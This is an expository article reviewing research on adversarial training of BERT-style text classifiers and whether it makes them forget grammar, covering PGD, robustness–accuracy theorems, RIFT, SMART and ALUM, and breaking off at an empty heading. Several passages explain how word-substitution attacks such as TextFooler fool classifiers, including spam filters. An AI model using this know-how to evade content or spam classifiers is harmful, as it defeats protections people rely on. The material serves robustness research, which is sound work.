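# Does adversarial training cost a language model its linguistic competence?

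## How a text classifier is adversarially trained and how its grammar is tested

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model resistant to inputs altered to mislead it. During training, a procedure changes each example, within a set limit, to raise the model's error as much as possible, and the model learns to give the right answer anyway. Researchers developed the method in image recognition. In language processing, much of the work on it concerns text classifiers, which are programs that label texts, for example as spam or not spam, or as favourable or unfavourable reviews.

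Most such classifiers begin as language models that have already learned a good deal of English grammar from raw text. Adversarial training adjusts the parameters that hold this knowledge. Some researchers find that this makes the model forget more grammar than ordinary training would, while others find that it forgets less. They disagree partly because they measure different things.

### From language model to film-review classifier

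The usual starting point is BERT, a language model from Google. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained it on English Wikipedia and a large collection of books, 3.3 billion words in all. In the main exercise, the training program picks 15% of the word pieces in a passage and hides most of them, and the model has to predict the originals from the words on both sides. To fill the blank in "The dogs that chased the cat ___ tired", it helps to know that the verb agrees with "dogs". The model gets better at the exercise by behaving as if it had a rule of agreement, though nobody gives it one.

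A developer turns this pretrained model into a classifier by adding one layer on top. BERT puts a special marker in front of every text, and the vector the network computes at the marker serves as a summary of the text. In the smaller version of BERT, that vector has 768 numbers, so a classifier with two labels adds 2 × 768 = 1,536 new weights to the 110 million old ones. Fine-tuning then adjusts all the weights, old and new, on labelled reviews. Because the labelling task doesn't reward the model for keeping its grammar, even ordinary fine-tuning, on unaltered examples only, can cause forgetting.

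Models of this size are small by 2026 standards, but people still use them. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, recommends them for narrow, fast decisions such as flagging spam, where a specialised model can answer in 10 to 70 milliseconds and a large generative model typically takes half a second to five seconds.

These classifiers are also easy to fool. In *TextAttack*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) describe a BERT classifier that labels "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% confidence, but labels "Spotless performance by the actor" as negative with 100% confidence.

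TextFooler, introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), found this replacement. It uses only the classifier's outputs. It deletes each word in turn to measure how much that word affects the prediction, then tries to replace the words, starting with the most influential. For each word, it collects up to 50 near-synonyms and discards any that have a different part of speech or change the sentence's meaning too much. It keeps the replacement that changes the predicted label or, if none does, the one that lowers the classifier's confidence most.

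On short film reviews, this attack cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% by replacing about one word in six. The size of the drop depends heavily on which words are replaced. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words at random positions, accuracy fell only to 68.3%.

### The objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a single formula. They had images in mind, but researchers on text have taken it over with little change:

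$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here x is a training example represented as numbers, y is its correct label, and the pair is drawn from the data D. The model f has parameters θ. The loss L grows as the model assigns less probability to the correct label. The perturbation is δ, and its maximum length is the perturbation budget ε.

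The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which is to find the δ within the budget that does the most damage on each example. The trainer then chooses the parameters that make this worst-case damage as small as possible on average. Mądry and colleagues point out that if the worst-case loss is small, no permitted perturbation can fool the model. That guarantee doesn't cover other perturbations, and nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so in practice everyone approximates it.

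For text, x is usually the list of word embeddings, the vectors that the model first looks up for each word or word piece. In *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019), ε limits the total perturbation across all the words of a text, however long it is.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD). Despite the name it climbs here, since the aim is to raise the loss. For one text it runs as follows:

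1. Start from a small random perturbation δ.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to δ, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest.
3. Scale the gradient to length 1, multiply it by a step size α, and add the result to δ.
4. If δ is now longer than ε, shrink it to length ε and keep its direction. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then update the model's parameters on the perturbed text.

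In a simplified example, the embedding has only two numbers, the budget is ε = 0.2, the step size is α = 0.04, and δ starts at zero to keep the arithmetic simple. Suppose the gradient always points in the direction (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 (0.36 + 0.64 = 1). The first step gives δ = (0.024, 0.032), and after five steps δ is (0.12, 0.16), whose length is 0.2. A sixth step would give (0.144, 0.192), with length 0.24. The projection divides this by 1.2, which returns δ to (0.12, 0.16), and every later step ends there too.

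In a real network the direction does change, because the gradient depends on the current δ. Suppose it has turned to (0.8, 0.6) by the sixth step. That step moves δ to (0.152, 0.184), and the projection brings it back to about (0.127, 0.154), a different point on the boundary. The later steps therefore move δ along the boundary in search of higher loss.

The proportions in this example come from Ebrahimi, Yang and Zhang (2021), *How Does Adversarial Fine-Tuning Benefit BERT?*, the main study supporting the view that adversarial training protects grammar. They took 20 steps, set α to a fifth of ε, and tried values of ε from 0.1 to 0.4. They also tried a single step of full length ε, which takes much less computation, but the 20-step version did better in most of their experiments. Each step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network, and Zhu and colleagues estimate that multi-step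 PGD slows training by about a factor of ten.

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, compared adversarial perturbations with random noise of the same size and found that every adversarial method beat every random one. They attribute this to the number of dimensions. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the gradient and so barely raises the loss. A 20-word review in BERT's embeddings has at least 20 × 768 = 15,360 numbers, and a random vector in that many dimensions typically has less than 1% of its length along any given direction.

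Studies also differ in how they use δ in training, which matters when comparing their results. Ebrahimi and colleagues train on the perturbed text alone. In *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) add the loss on the perturbed text to the loss on the original, so their model also trains on clean examples. FreeLB, the method of Zhu and colleagues, collects the parameter gradients at every PGD step and applies their average in one update, so the passes PGD already requires also contribute to training.

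### Perturbing embeddings or replacing words

All of this requires an input that can change by a small amount, as when a pixel becomes 1% brighter. No English word is 1% different from "perfect". Researchers have dealt with this problem in two ways.

Embedding-space training adds the perturbation to the word vectors, where small changes are possible and gradients are available. Miyato and colleagues introduced this method for text to improve accuracy on ordinary texts. They wrote that it was "no longer intended as a defense against an adversary", because a perturbed vector matches no word and an attacker presumably has no access to the embedding layer. Zhu and colleagues had the same aim, but also wrote that an adversary working on embeddings is strictly stronger than one working on text, because it can make changes that no choice of words could produce. That is true only if the limit on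 the perturbation's size, ε, is large enough to reach the vectors of replacement words, which can lie well beyond a small ε.

In word-substitution training, an attack such as TextFooler replaces words in the training examples, usually with near-synonyms, and the model trains on the results under the original labels. In the procedure of Morris and colleagues, the model first trains on clean texts for some epochs (passes through the data). The attack then rewrites every training text, and the rewritten set replaces the original. The attack periodically regenerates this set to target the model's current weaknesses.

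Finding the inner maximum now means searching over combinations of word substitutions. Altinisik and colleagues note that a text of m words with n candidate replacements for each has (n + 1)^m versions. For a 20-word review with 50 candidates per word, that is 51^20, or more than 10^34. Attacks therefore use shortcuts such as TextFooler's ranked list, but the search is still slow. Fine-tuning BERT on long film reviews took Altinisik and colleagues 79 minutes with ordinary training, 158 minutes with three-step PGD on embeddings, and about 1,500 to 1,600 minutes with word substitution.

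The substituted texts can also be bad English. Jin and colleagues found sentences such as "A man with headphones is motorcycle", where the attack had replaced "biking" with a noun. Training on such sentences is awkward when studying how adversarial training affects grammar.

Both kinds remain in use. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) study models that rank search results or score chatbot answers, applying both PGD on embeddings and edits to the text itself. They find that training against one attack often fails to protect against another.

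### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and linguistic competence

Claims that adversarial training "hurts" or "helps" a language model can refer to any of three things. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test texts that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is that share after an attack has altered the texts. Linguistic competence is how well the model captures grammar (agreement, word order, sentence structure), regardless of its score on the labelling task.

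Instead of robust accuracy, many papers report an attack success rate, which is the share of attacked texts on which the attack changes the model's answer. A lower rate is better for the defender. In the film-review experiment of Jin and colleagues, BERT's accuracy fell by 74.5 points, from 86.0% to 11.5%, so the attack succeeded on about 87% of the reviews that BERT had originally classified correctly.

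Adversarial training can raise a model's robust accuracy while lowering its clean accuracy. Morris and colleagues trained a small recurrent network, an older design than BERT, on 3,000 film-review sentences. Training against TextFooler raised its accuracy under that attack from 2.23% to 29.63%, but clean accuracy fell from 77.30% to 61.85%. Robust accuracy also depends on the attack. Under HotFlip, which uses gradients to choose replacement words, the same adversarially trained network scored 55.75%, compared with 64.57% for the undefended one.

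*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) reports a similar result for a BERT spam filter. After training on a limited class of character edits, the filter resisted unseen edits of the same class almost as well as a fully adversarially trained one, but its resistance to other kinds of attack was much weaker and uneven.

Embedding-space training tends to produce a different pattern. When Altinisik and colleagues trained BERT on short film reviews with PGD, its clean accuracy rose from 85.27% to 86.59%, but the training did little to defend it against four word-replacing attacks, whose average success rate fell only from 62.0% to 60.5%. Neither figure measures grammar, which needs separate tests.

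### Minimal pairs and probes

A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one place, one grammatical and the other not. Ebrahimi and colleagues use "A teacher wasn't insulted by Julie" and "A teacher wasn't died by Julie", which is ungrammatical because "die" takes no object and so has no passive. They blank out the word that differs and feed the model the rest. The model passes if BERT's language-modelling layer scores "insulted" higher than "died". A model that guesses passes 50% of pairs on average.

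A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on the model's internal vectors to see whether a property can be read from them, such as each word's part of speech or which other word it depends on in the sentence. The model stays fixed while the probe is trained. A good score means the information is present in the vectors, whether or not the model uses it. Because the probe also learns from labelled examples, part of its score may reflect that learning rather than what the vectors contain, so it is more useful to compare two models using the same kind of probe.

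Classifiers with nearly the same clean accuracy can differ widely on tests of grammar. Ebrahimi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to sort news by topic, once in the ordinary way and once adversarially. Clean accuracy was 94.34% for the ordinary model and 93.72% for the adversarial one. The researchers then used minimal pairs to test anaphor agreement, the rule that allows "Many girls insulted themselves" and forbids "Many girls insulted herself". On one large set of pairs, the pretrained model scored 95.26%, the adversarially trained model 90.68% and the ordinarily fine-tuned model 65.00%.

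The size of that gap depends heavily on the test set. On a different collection of pairs for the same rule, the adversarially trained model got 98.08% and the ordinary one 95.02%. But a topic classifier can clearly lose grammar without this showing in its clean accuracy. This may be because sorting news by topic is mostly a matter of spotting words. In the same study, the ordinary model still labelled 90.24% of news items correctly when the words in each were in random order.

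### The datasets

Studies in this area reuse the same few text datasets. Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015), in *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, extracted AG News and the DBpedia dataset from larger sources. Pang and Lee (2004), in *A Sentimental Education*, built SUBJ on the convenient assumption that review snippets are opinion and sentences from plot summaries are mostly fact.

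Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) generated the minimal pairs in *BLiMP* from linguist-written templates and a vocabulary of more than 3,000 items. People judged a sample, and the majority agreed with the intended answer 96.4% of the time. In the table, the figures for MR and IMDB come from Jin and colleagues, those for SST-2 from Devlin and colleagues, and those for RCV1 from Miyato and colleagues.

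| Dataset | What the model has to decide | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| MR | Sentiment: favourable or unfavourable | About 10,000 film-review snippets, 20 words long on average |
| SST-2 | Sentiment | Single sentences from film reviews, 67,000 for training |
| IMDB | Sentiment | 50,000 full film reviews, 215 words long on average |
| SUBJ | Subjectivity: opinion or fact | 5,000 review snippets and 5,000 plot-summary sentences |
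| AG News | Topic: world, sports, business, or science and technology | 120,000 news items for training, title and description only |
| RCV1 | Topic, with 55 classes | Reuters news articles, 15,564 for training |
| DBpedia | Ontology class: which of 14 kinds of thing an article describes | 560,000 Wikipedia titles and abstracts for training |
| BLiMP | Which sentence of a minimal pair is acceptable | 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, covering 12 areas of English grammar; for testing only |

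## The case that defence makes a model forget

In image recognition, adversarially trained networks usually score lower on unaltered pictures than ordinary networks. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that for some data no training method can make a network robust without this loss of accuracy. Dong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?*, argue that adversarial fine-tuning also makes pretrained language models forget general linguistic features they learned from raw text.

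### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues work with invented data. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 numerical features. The first feature is reliable, equalling y with probability p, say 95%, and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

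With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the right sign 51.2% of the time, barely better than chance. But averaging all 10,000 reduces the noise to a standard deviation of 0.01, so the average typically lies three standard deviations on the correct side of zero and has the right sign 99.87% of the time. A classifier trained only for accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features, since the reliable feature is right only 95% of the time.

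An adversary that can shift every feature by up to ε = 2η = 0.06 can't flip the sign of the reliable feature, which is always 1 or −1. But it can subtract 0.06y from each weak feature, which moves their mean from 0.03y to −0.03y and makes them look exactly like the features of an example with the opposite label. The averaging classifier's accuracy then falls from 99.87% to 0.13%.

The theorem covers every possible classifier, however anyone trains it. If e is the share of unaltered examples that it gets wrong, then against an adversary with ε ≥ 2η

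$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,e$$

With p = 0.95, the factor is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy illustrates why. On clean data, the reliable feature conflicts with the weak ones in 5% of examples, and in those examples the weak ones are right. Because the classifier errs on at most 1% of examples, it can follow the reliable feature in at most a fifth of the conflicts. Under attack, the conflict arises in 95% of examples, and the reliable feature is right. The classifier can't distinguish these conflicts from the clean ones, so it still follows the reliable feature at most a fifth of the time and gets at most 0.95 × 0.2 = 19% of examples right. (It could also predict against both kinds of feature when they agree, but that would lose many more clean examples than it gained attacked ones.) The ceiling rises to 76% at 96% clean accuracy and to 95% at 95% clean accuracy.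 A classifier reaches that last ceiling by using the reliable feature alone.

More training data doesn't help, because the conflict is in the data distribution. Tsipras and colleagues also prove that, for one kind of linear classifier and a slightly larger η, adversarial training gives every weak feature a weight of zero. The defence works by discarding these features, which would be useful when nobody is attacking, and the resulting classifier is 95% accurate with or without an attack.

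In their experiments on real images, however, adversarial training could raise clean accuracy when training examples were few, most visibly on handwritten digits, and lowered it only once examples were plentiful. The small rise that Altinisik and colleagues saw on about 10,000 short film reviews may be the same effect.

### What the weak features would be in text

In a film review, the weak features would be the many words that occur slightly more often with one verdict than with the other. Each predicts the verdict poorly by itself, but a long review contains dozens of them. Replacing a word with a near-synonym can remove or reverse this evidence without changing the reviewer's opinion. The classifier that classified "perfect" as praise and "spotless" as criticism had presumably learned associations of this sort.

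In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness of NLP Models by Information Bottleneck*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) trained text classifiers to filter out features that predict the label well but are easy to manipulate. They report a large gain in robust accuracy and almost no loss of clean accuracy on SST-2, AG News and IMDB. This suggests that on these datasets the easily manipulated features add little to the robust ones. If so, the trade-off in the theorem would be small.

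The theorem also depends on giving the adversary a separate limit for each feature. Word substitution is similar, since the attacker may be free to replace any word in the text. Embedding-space training usually limits the total length of the perturbation instead. Shifting 10,000 weak features by 0.06 each requires a total length of 0.06 × √10,000 = 6, whereas a shift of just over 1 flips the reliable feature. With a total limit of 1.1, the averaging classifier would still be right about 97% of the time, and the classifier that uses only the reliable feature would always be wrong. The proof is therefore a reason to expect a loss from word-substitution training, but a much weaker reason to expect one from embedding-space training.

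### Natural error and boundary error

A classifier can fail under attack in two ways. It may already get the unaltered text wrong, or it may get it right but so narrowly that a permitted perturbation changes the answer. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, call the first natural error and the second boundary error, and write

$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}$$

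Jin and colleagues attacked a BERT classifier on short film reviews. Its natural error was 14.0%, and the attack added 74.5 points, for a robust error of 88.5%. The boundary error is therefore at least 74.5 points, since a stronger attack might have found more errors.

Although the equation holds for every classifier, the two errors conflict only where reducing the boundary error raises the natural error. In an extreme example from Zhang and colleagues, the inputs are points on a line from 0 to 1, cut into strips of width ε with alternating labels. A classifier that has learned the strips makes no natural errors, but its boundary error is 100% because every point lies within ε of a strip with the other label. A classifier that always answers "positive" has learned nothing, yet it is more robust, with a natural error of 50% and no boundary error.

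Their training method, TRADES, adds to the usual classification loss a penalty for predictions that change between the original and the perturbed input. The weight of the penalty is 1/λ. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, raising this weight from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 26.5% to 50.6% and reduced clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, the same change reduced clean accuracy only from 99.4% to 99.2%. They suggest this is probably because the task is easier.

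### Whether the classes lie far apart

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, reply that such examples don't resemble real data. They searched four image datasets for the closest pairs of pictures with different labels, measuring distance as the largest difference at any one pixel. In CIFAR-10 the closest training pair was 0.212 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, while the usual limit on perturbations is 0.031. The gap was more than twice the limit in all four datasets, after they set aside a handful of duplicated or very noisy pictures.

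They then prove that if examples of different classes are always at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and withstands every perturbation up to r. It assigns each input to the class with the nearest member. A perturbed example is at most r from its own class and at least 2r − r = r from any other, so its label doesn't change. The data of Tsipras and colleagues don't meet this condition because the reliable feature is sometimes wrong and a normal distribution has no outer limit, so the two classes overlap.

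This proof shows that a good classifier exists, but not that training will find it. Yang and colleagues got 93.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images with ordinary training and 83.5% with adversarial training. The adversarially trained network still classified 99.8% of its training images correctly, and they conclude that current robust training generalises badly. Dropout, a standard remedy that switches off random parts of the network during training, raised the 83.5% to 85.2%.

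They measured only images, and it isn't obvious that texts meet the condition. Two reviews with opposite verdicts can differ by a single word, so the gap between the classes may be no larger than the distance between two word vectors. For word substitution, the condition would be that permitted swaps never turn a favourable and an unfavourable review into the same text. A list of synonyms might satisfy this, but only if it is chosen carefully.

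If the problem is poor generalisation, though, a pretrained language model should have an advantage, because it starts with features learned from billions of words. It would lose that advantage if adversarial training destroyed those features.

### Why adversarial fine-tuning might forget more

Dong and colleagues give two reasons why adversarial training might make a model forget what it learned in pretraining. Adversarial examples lie outside the distribution of texts the model was pretrained on, so fitting them pulls the weights further from their starting point. Adversarial fine-tuning also tends to need several times as many passes as ordinary fine-tuning to converge, which gives the weights more time to drift. They add that a robust classifier needs its pretrained features more, because adversarial training is prone to overfitting.

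In their experiments, the attacker may replace any word with a word of similar meaning. During training, each altered word is represented by a weighted mixture of the vectors of its permitted substitutes, so the search for the worst mixture can use gradients. The method is a hybrid because synonyms limit the changes, but the vectors the model trains on may not match any actual word.

For a text x with label y and an altered version x̂, the loss is

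$$-\log q(y\mid x)\;+\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid\hat x)\big)$$

where q gives the classifier's probabilities for the labels. The first term rewards the correct answer on the original text. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and it penalises any change of prediction between the original and the altered text. Its weight β plays the same part as 1/λ in TRADES.

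Suppose the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.90 on the original review and 0.60 on the altered one. With natural logarithms, the first term is 0.105 and the divergence is 0.226. Dong and colleagues set β to 10 on IMDB, which makes the second term 2.26, more than twenty times the first. Even a drop from 0.90 to 0.85 would make the two terms about equal. Training therefore penalises inconsistent predictions far more than wrong ones. They chose this β because it gave the best robust accuracy.

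The original text at least remains in the loss. Without it, a model can forget in another sense, by getting worse at ordinary examples of the task it is learning. *VAULT* (2025) describes this problem for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and addresses it by mixing original examples back into the training data. But mixing can make a model less robust. When Tsipras and colleagues left half of each CIFAR-10 batch unaltered, at the largest per-pixel budget they tried, clean accuracy rose from 79.6% to 84.7% and robust accuracy fell from 41.9% to 37.6%.

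### Weight distance as a measure of forgetting

As direct evidence of forgetting, Dong and colleagues measure the relative straight-line distance between the fine-tuned model's weights and the pretrained ones, treating each set as one long vector. This distance kept growing during adversarial fine-tuning on IMDB. It was also larger at the last epoch when β was higher, so a stronger emphasis on robustness moved the model further from its pretrained weights.

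But distance between weights isn't the same as loss of knowledge. In a network of purely linear layers, doubling one layer's weights and halving the next layer's moves the weights a long way but leaves every output unchanged. A small change to certain weights can also ruin a particular ability. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that distance in weights is an imperfect proxy for a change in what the model computes.

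Later work on generative models supports this doubt. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, fine-tuned a language model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and measured forgetting as the drop in scores on unrelated benchmarks. The size of the weight change didn't consistently track forgetting. The KL divergence between the outputs of the original and fine-tuned models on the new task predicted it better. A curve fitted to this divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language model and 96% in a small image network.

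That measure has problems too. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports that a larger divergence went with more forgetting on one dataset, but often with less forgetting of instruction-following on another. It had only six data points for each combination of model and task. The measure also doesn't apply directly to a BERT classifier, because the classifier outputs probabilities of labels and the pretrained model outputs probabilities of words.

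Experiments by Dong and colleagues also count against the idea that moving away from the pretrained weights is what harms the model. If it were, penalizing that movement should help, and one of their baselines does this. Under one of their two attacks, the penalty slightly lowered robust accuracy in all four combinations of model and dataset. Under the other, it raised robust accuracy on IMDB but lowered it on SNLI, a natural language inference dataset.

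### RIFT

Dong and colleagues therefore designed a remedy that works on features instead of weights. They call it Robust Informative Fine-Tuning (RIFT). Here a text's features are the vector that BERT computes at the marker in front of it. RIFT keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained model and rewards the model in training for producing features that remain informative about those of the copy. Formally, if S stands for the new features, T for the pretrained ones and Y for the label, the aim is to maximise

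$$I(S;Y) + I(S;T\mid Y)$$

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reveals about another. The first term asks the features to predict the label. The second asks them to preserve whatever else the pretrained features contain, among texts with the same label.

Nobody can compute the second term exactly for a large network, so RIFT replaces it with a matching exercise:

1. Take a batch of N texts with the same label, and find an adversarial version of each.
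2. Compute the new model's features for each altered text and the frozen model's features for each original.
3. Score how similar each altered text's features are to those of all N originals, after passing both through small additional networks.
4. Penalise the new model when the matching original doesn't stand out.

The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, divided by 0.2. Suppose N = 4, and an altered review has a cosine of 0.8 with its own original and 0.2 with each of the other three. The similarities are then 4 and 1. The probability of the right original is e⁴ / (e⁴ + 3e) ≈ 0.87, and the loss is −log 0.87 ≈ 0.14, compared with 1.39 for a uniform guess. RIFT multiplies this loss by a weight α and adds it to the adversarial loss. The best α for robust accuracy was 0.1 on IMDB and 0.7 on SNLI.

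The frozen model receives only the original texts, because the altered ones may lie outside the data on which its features are useful. Each batch is also restricted to texts with the same label. Matching pushes the features of different texts apart, and doing this across the whole dataset would work against the classifier, which has to bring texts with the same label together. When Dong and colleagues dropped the restriction, BERT's accuracy on attacked IMDB reviews fell from 77.2% to 76.1%.

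That last figure is for the Genetic attack, which keeps 60 altered versions of a text and recombines the most damaging ones for up to 40 rounds. Under this attack, BERT scored 38.1% on IMDB after ordinary fine-tuning, 74.8% after adversarial fine-tuning and 77.2% with RIFT. Under PWWS, which picks words by their influence on the prediction, the figures were 40.7%, 68.3% and 70.1%. RIFT also beat plain adversarial fine-tuning on SNLI, and with RoBERTa, which has the same design as BERT but more pretraining. RIFT's gains were consistent, ranging from 0.9 to 3.2 points, but small compared with those from adversarial fine-tuning alone.

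### How much of the cost is forgetting

If forgetting explained the loss of clean accuracy, a remedy for forgetting should recover much of it. The clean accuracies that Dong and colleagues report make it possible to check:

| Model and dataset | Ordinary fine-tuning | Adversarial fine-tuning | With RIFT | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, IMDB | 93.1% | 78.1% or 74.6% | 78.3% | 1% or 20% |
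| RoBERTa, IMDB | 94.9% | 80.1% | 84.2% | 28% |
| BERT, SNLI | 89.2% | 79.4% | 80.5% | 11% |
| RoBERTa, SNLI | 91.3% | 87.1% | 87.9% | 19% |

The first row has two values because the paper gives two figures for what appears to be the same model, adversarially fine-tuned without RIFT. The main text gives 78.1% and the appendix gives 74.6%. The higher figure is more plausible, because an attack can't raise accuracy on a given set of texts and this model scored 74.8% under the Genetic attack. However, the attacks used only 1,000 reviews, so sampling could explain the 0.2-point difference between 74.6% and 74.8%.

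In the main text's figures, adversarial fine-tuning lowered BERT's clean accuracy on IMDB by 15.0 points, and RIFT recovered 0.2 of them. Even in the row most favourable to RIFT, more than 70% of the loss remains, so most of the loss probably has a source other than forgetting. The high β is an obvious candidate, since it makes the classifier treat all permitted substitutes alike, including those that hint at the verdict. Tsipras and colleagues describe this kind of loss, which would arise even if the model forgot nothing. RIFT may also repair only part of the forgetting, in which case the share of the loss it recovers underestimates the share due to forgetting. But tripling α on IMDB, from 0.1 to 0.3, left BERT's clean accuracy at 78.3% and reduced its robust accuracy.

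The best evidence for the forgetting view comes from RoBERTa on IMDB. Adding a feature-preserving term to adversarial fine-tuning raised clean accuracy by 4.1 points, while adding the same kind of term to ordinary fine-tuning raised it by only about 0.3. We would expect this if adversarial training damaged the pretrained features more than ordinary training does. However, the 4.1-point gain is reported in the appendix, whose figure for BERT on the same dataset is doubtful.

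None of this shows that the model lost any grammar. Dong and colleagues write of "generic and robust linguistic features", but report no tests with minimal pairs or probes in their main text or appendix. RIFT's matching exercise doesn't require grammar. A model could match an altered review to its original by the film it discusses or the names it mentions, even if it could no longer tell "themselves" from "herself". Ebrahimi and colleagues tested grammar directly and found that adversarially trained models kept more of it than ordinarily fine-tuned ones.

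## The case that adversarial training protects syntax

Language researchers mostly took up embedding-space training to raise clean accuracy, and it often did. Ebrahimi and colleagues argue that this gain occurs because adversarial training keeps a model from forgetting the syntax it learned in pretraining.

### Adversarial training as an aid to accuracy

When Miyato and colleagues trained a recurrent network with adversarial perturbations to its word embeddings, its error on IMDB fell from 7.39% to 6.21%. But the embeddings came to reflect grammatical role less and the sentiment of the review more. With the baseline method, "bad" was among the ten nearest neighbours of "good", since both are adjectives that modify the same nouns. After adversarial training, it was the 19th nearest.

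Zhu and colleagues report that FreeLB raised BERT's overall score on GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4. One of these tasks, CoLA, tests whether a model can judge if a sentence is grammatically acceptable. The score is a correlation with the right answers, where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. On the development set, FreeLB raised the median CoLA score of the larger RoBERTa model from 67.57 to 71.12, but an ensemble of seven such models gained only 0.2 points on the official test set. Because CoLA also trains the model on grammar judgements, it measures how well a model learns grammar when trained to do so, rather than how much grammar it retains after training on film reviews.

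Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, added a penalty to the ordinary loss L:

$$L(\theta)+\lambda\,\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}_S\big(f_\theta(x),\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)$$

KL_S is the KL divergence summed over both directions, so the second term penalises any change in the model's predictions under the worst permitted perturbation. A separate proximal term penalises updates that move the predictions far from those of recent versions of the model. With both penalties, BERT's CoLA score rose from 54.7 to 59.1.

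Jiang and colleagues also removed each part in turn. On MNLI, a large dataset for natural language inference, accuracy was 84.5% with ordinary fine-tuning, 85.6% with both parts, 85.4% with the adversarial part alone and 84.8% with the proximal part alone. On RTE, an inference dataset with only 2,500 training examples, the proximal part alone, which uses no adversarial perturbation, raised accuracy from 63.5% to 70.8%, almost as high as the 71.2% reached with both parts.

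In *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020) replaced the worst-case δ with random noise. Their method, R3F, matched or beat FreeLB and SMART on many tasks. Its best CoLA score was 71.2, compared with 71.1 for FreeLB and 70.6 for SMART. Miyato and colleagues had found random noise clearly weaker than adversarial perturbations, but they used an older kind of network and much larger perturbations.

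Aghajanyan and colleagues also tested how much general information survives fine-tuning. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on SST-2, froze it, and trained a single linear layer on top for each of six other GLUE tasks. Ordinary fine-tuning did worst, SMART did better, and one of the two random-noise variants did best on every task. They call the loss of useful features representational collapse. *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse* (2022) counts FreeLB among the methods that limit collapse, but distinguishes collapse from forgetting, because features can lose expressive power whether or not the model gets worse at its pretraining task.

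These results count against the claim of Dong and colleagues that robust training makes a model forget more. They also raise the possibility that any penalty for unstable predictions would work as well as an adversarial one. For example, *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), an entry in a language-processing contest, reports the same score, 57.53, with FreeLB and with a consistency penalty that takes less computation. The team kept the consistency penalty for its larger model.

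### Adversarial training during pretraining

Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, applied the method earlier, during pretraining. Their procedure, ALUM, trains BERT on Wikipedia for 500,000 ordinary steps and then for another 500,000 with a SMART-style penalty. The penalty compares the model's word predictions before and after the perturbation, rather than comparing the perturbed prediction with the hidden word, because other words would often fit the blank equally well.

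After ordinary fine-tuning, the ALUM model scored 90.8 on SQuAD, a test of answering questions about a passage, compared with 88.5 for standard BERT. Adversarial steps are slower, so Liu and colleagues also trained a standard BERT for 1.6 million steps, which took about as long as ALUM's training. It scored 89.6, so roughly half of the gain came from longer training. On MNLI, ALUM scored 85.8%, standard BERT 84.5% and the longer-trained BERT 85.0%.

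The evidence from RoBERTa is cleaner, because more ordinary pretraining barely helped it. A further 100,000 ordinary steps raised the large model's MNLI accuracy only from 90.2% to 90.3%, while the same number of ALUM steps raised it to 90.9%. On CoLA, the only test of grammar that Liu and colleagues report, ALUM raised the large model's score only from 67.8 to 68.2 and left the base model's at 63.6.

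"Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models" also reports better robustness, measured as accuracy on fixed sets of difficult examples. One of these sets, ANLI, consists of inference problems that people wrote to fool earlier models. BERT's accuracy on it rose from 47.4% to 50.1% with ALUM, and to 47.8% with longer ordinary pretraining. The paper did not test the ALUM model against attacks tailored to its weaknesses.

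ALUM shows that a model can learn language well while its embeddings are perturbed. But pretraining rewards correct grammar throughout, unlike fine-tuning on a task such as classifying film reviews. Ebrahimi and colleagues examine the fine-tuning stage.

### The film-review classifier

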